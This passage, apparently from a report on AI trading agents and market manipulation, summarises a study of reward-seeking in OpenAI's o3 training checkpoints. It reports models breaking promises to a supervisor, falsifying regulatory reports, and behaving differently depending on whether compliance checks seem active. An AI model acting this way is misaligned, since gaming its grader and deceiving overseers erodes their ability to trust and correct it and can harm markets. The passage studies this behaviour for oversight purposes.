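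Deterrence also has to work earlier when a firm uses a learning agent. A human trader can decide not to spoof when placing an order, but the firm has to act before it knows whether its agent would manipulate the market. Fines for poor testing might therefore prevent more manipulation than larger fines for spoofing. There is little experience to go on, and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, warns that lessons from human traders may not carry over to markets full of autonomous algorithms.

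### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Even if the reward includes compliance, a sophisticated agent might learn to satisfy whoever checks it instead of following the rules. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in OpenAI's language model o3. They used versions saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

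The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
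|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

The study is more relevant to a language model that a firm trains for both profit and compliance than to agents like Byrd's. Such a model might trade lawfully when its context suggests that the compliance score will count, and manipulate the market otherwise. The study does not apply directly to Byrd's agents because they have no concept of a grader. Their policies reflect the rewards they received in training, regardless of what anyone tells them about surveillance.

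The 9% figure is also mildly encouraging because it suggests a compliance score could restrain even a model that acts mostly to raise its grade, if the model predicts that the score will apply. A firm could check this by running the same trading test with and without signs that surveillance is on. Højmark and colleagues did not test trading, so it is unknown whether a model trained for profit would behave differently in the two conditions.
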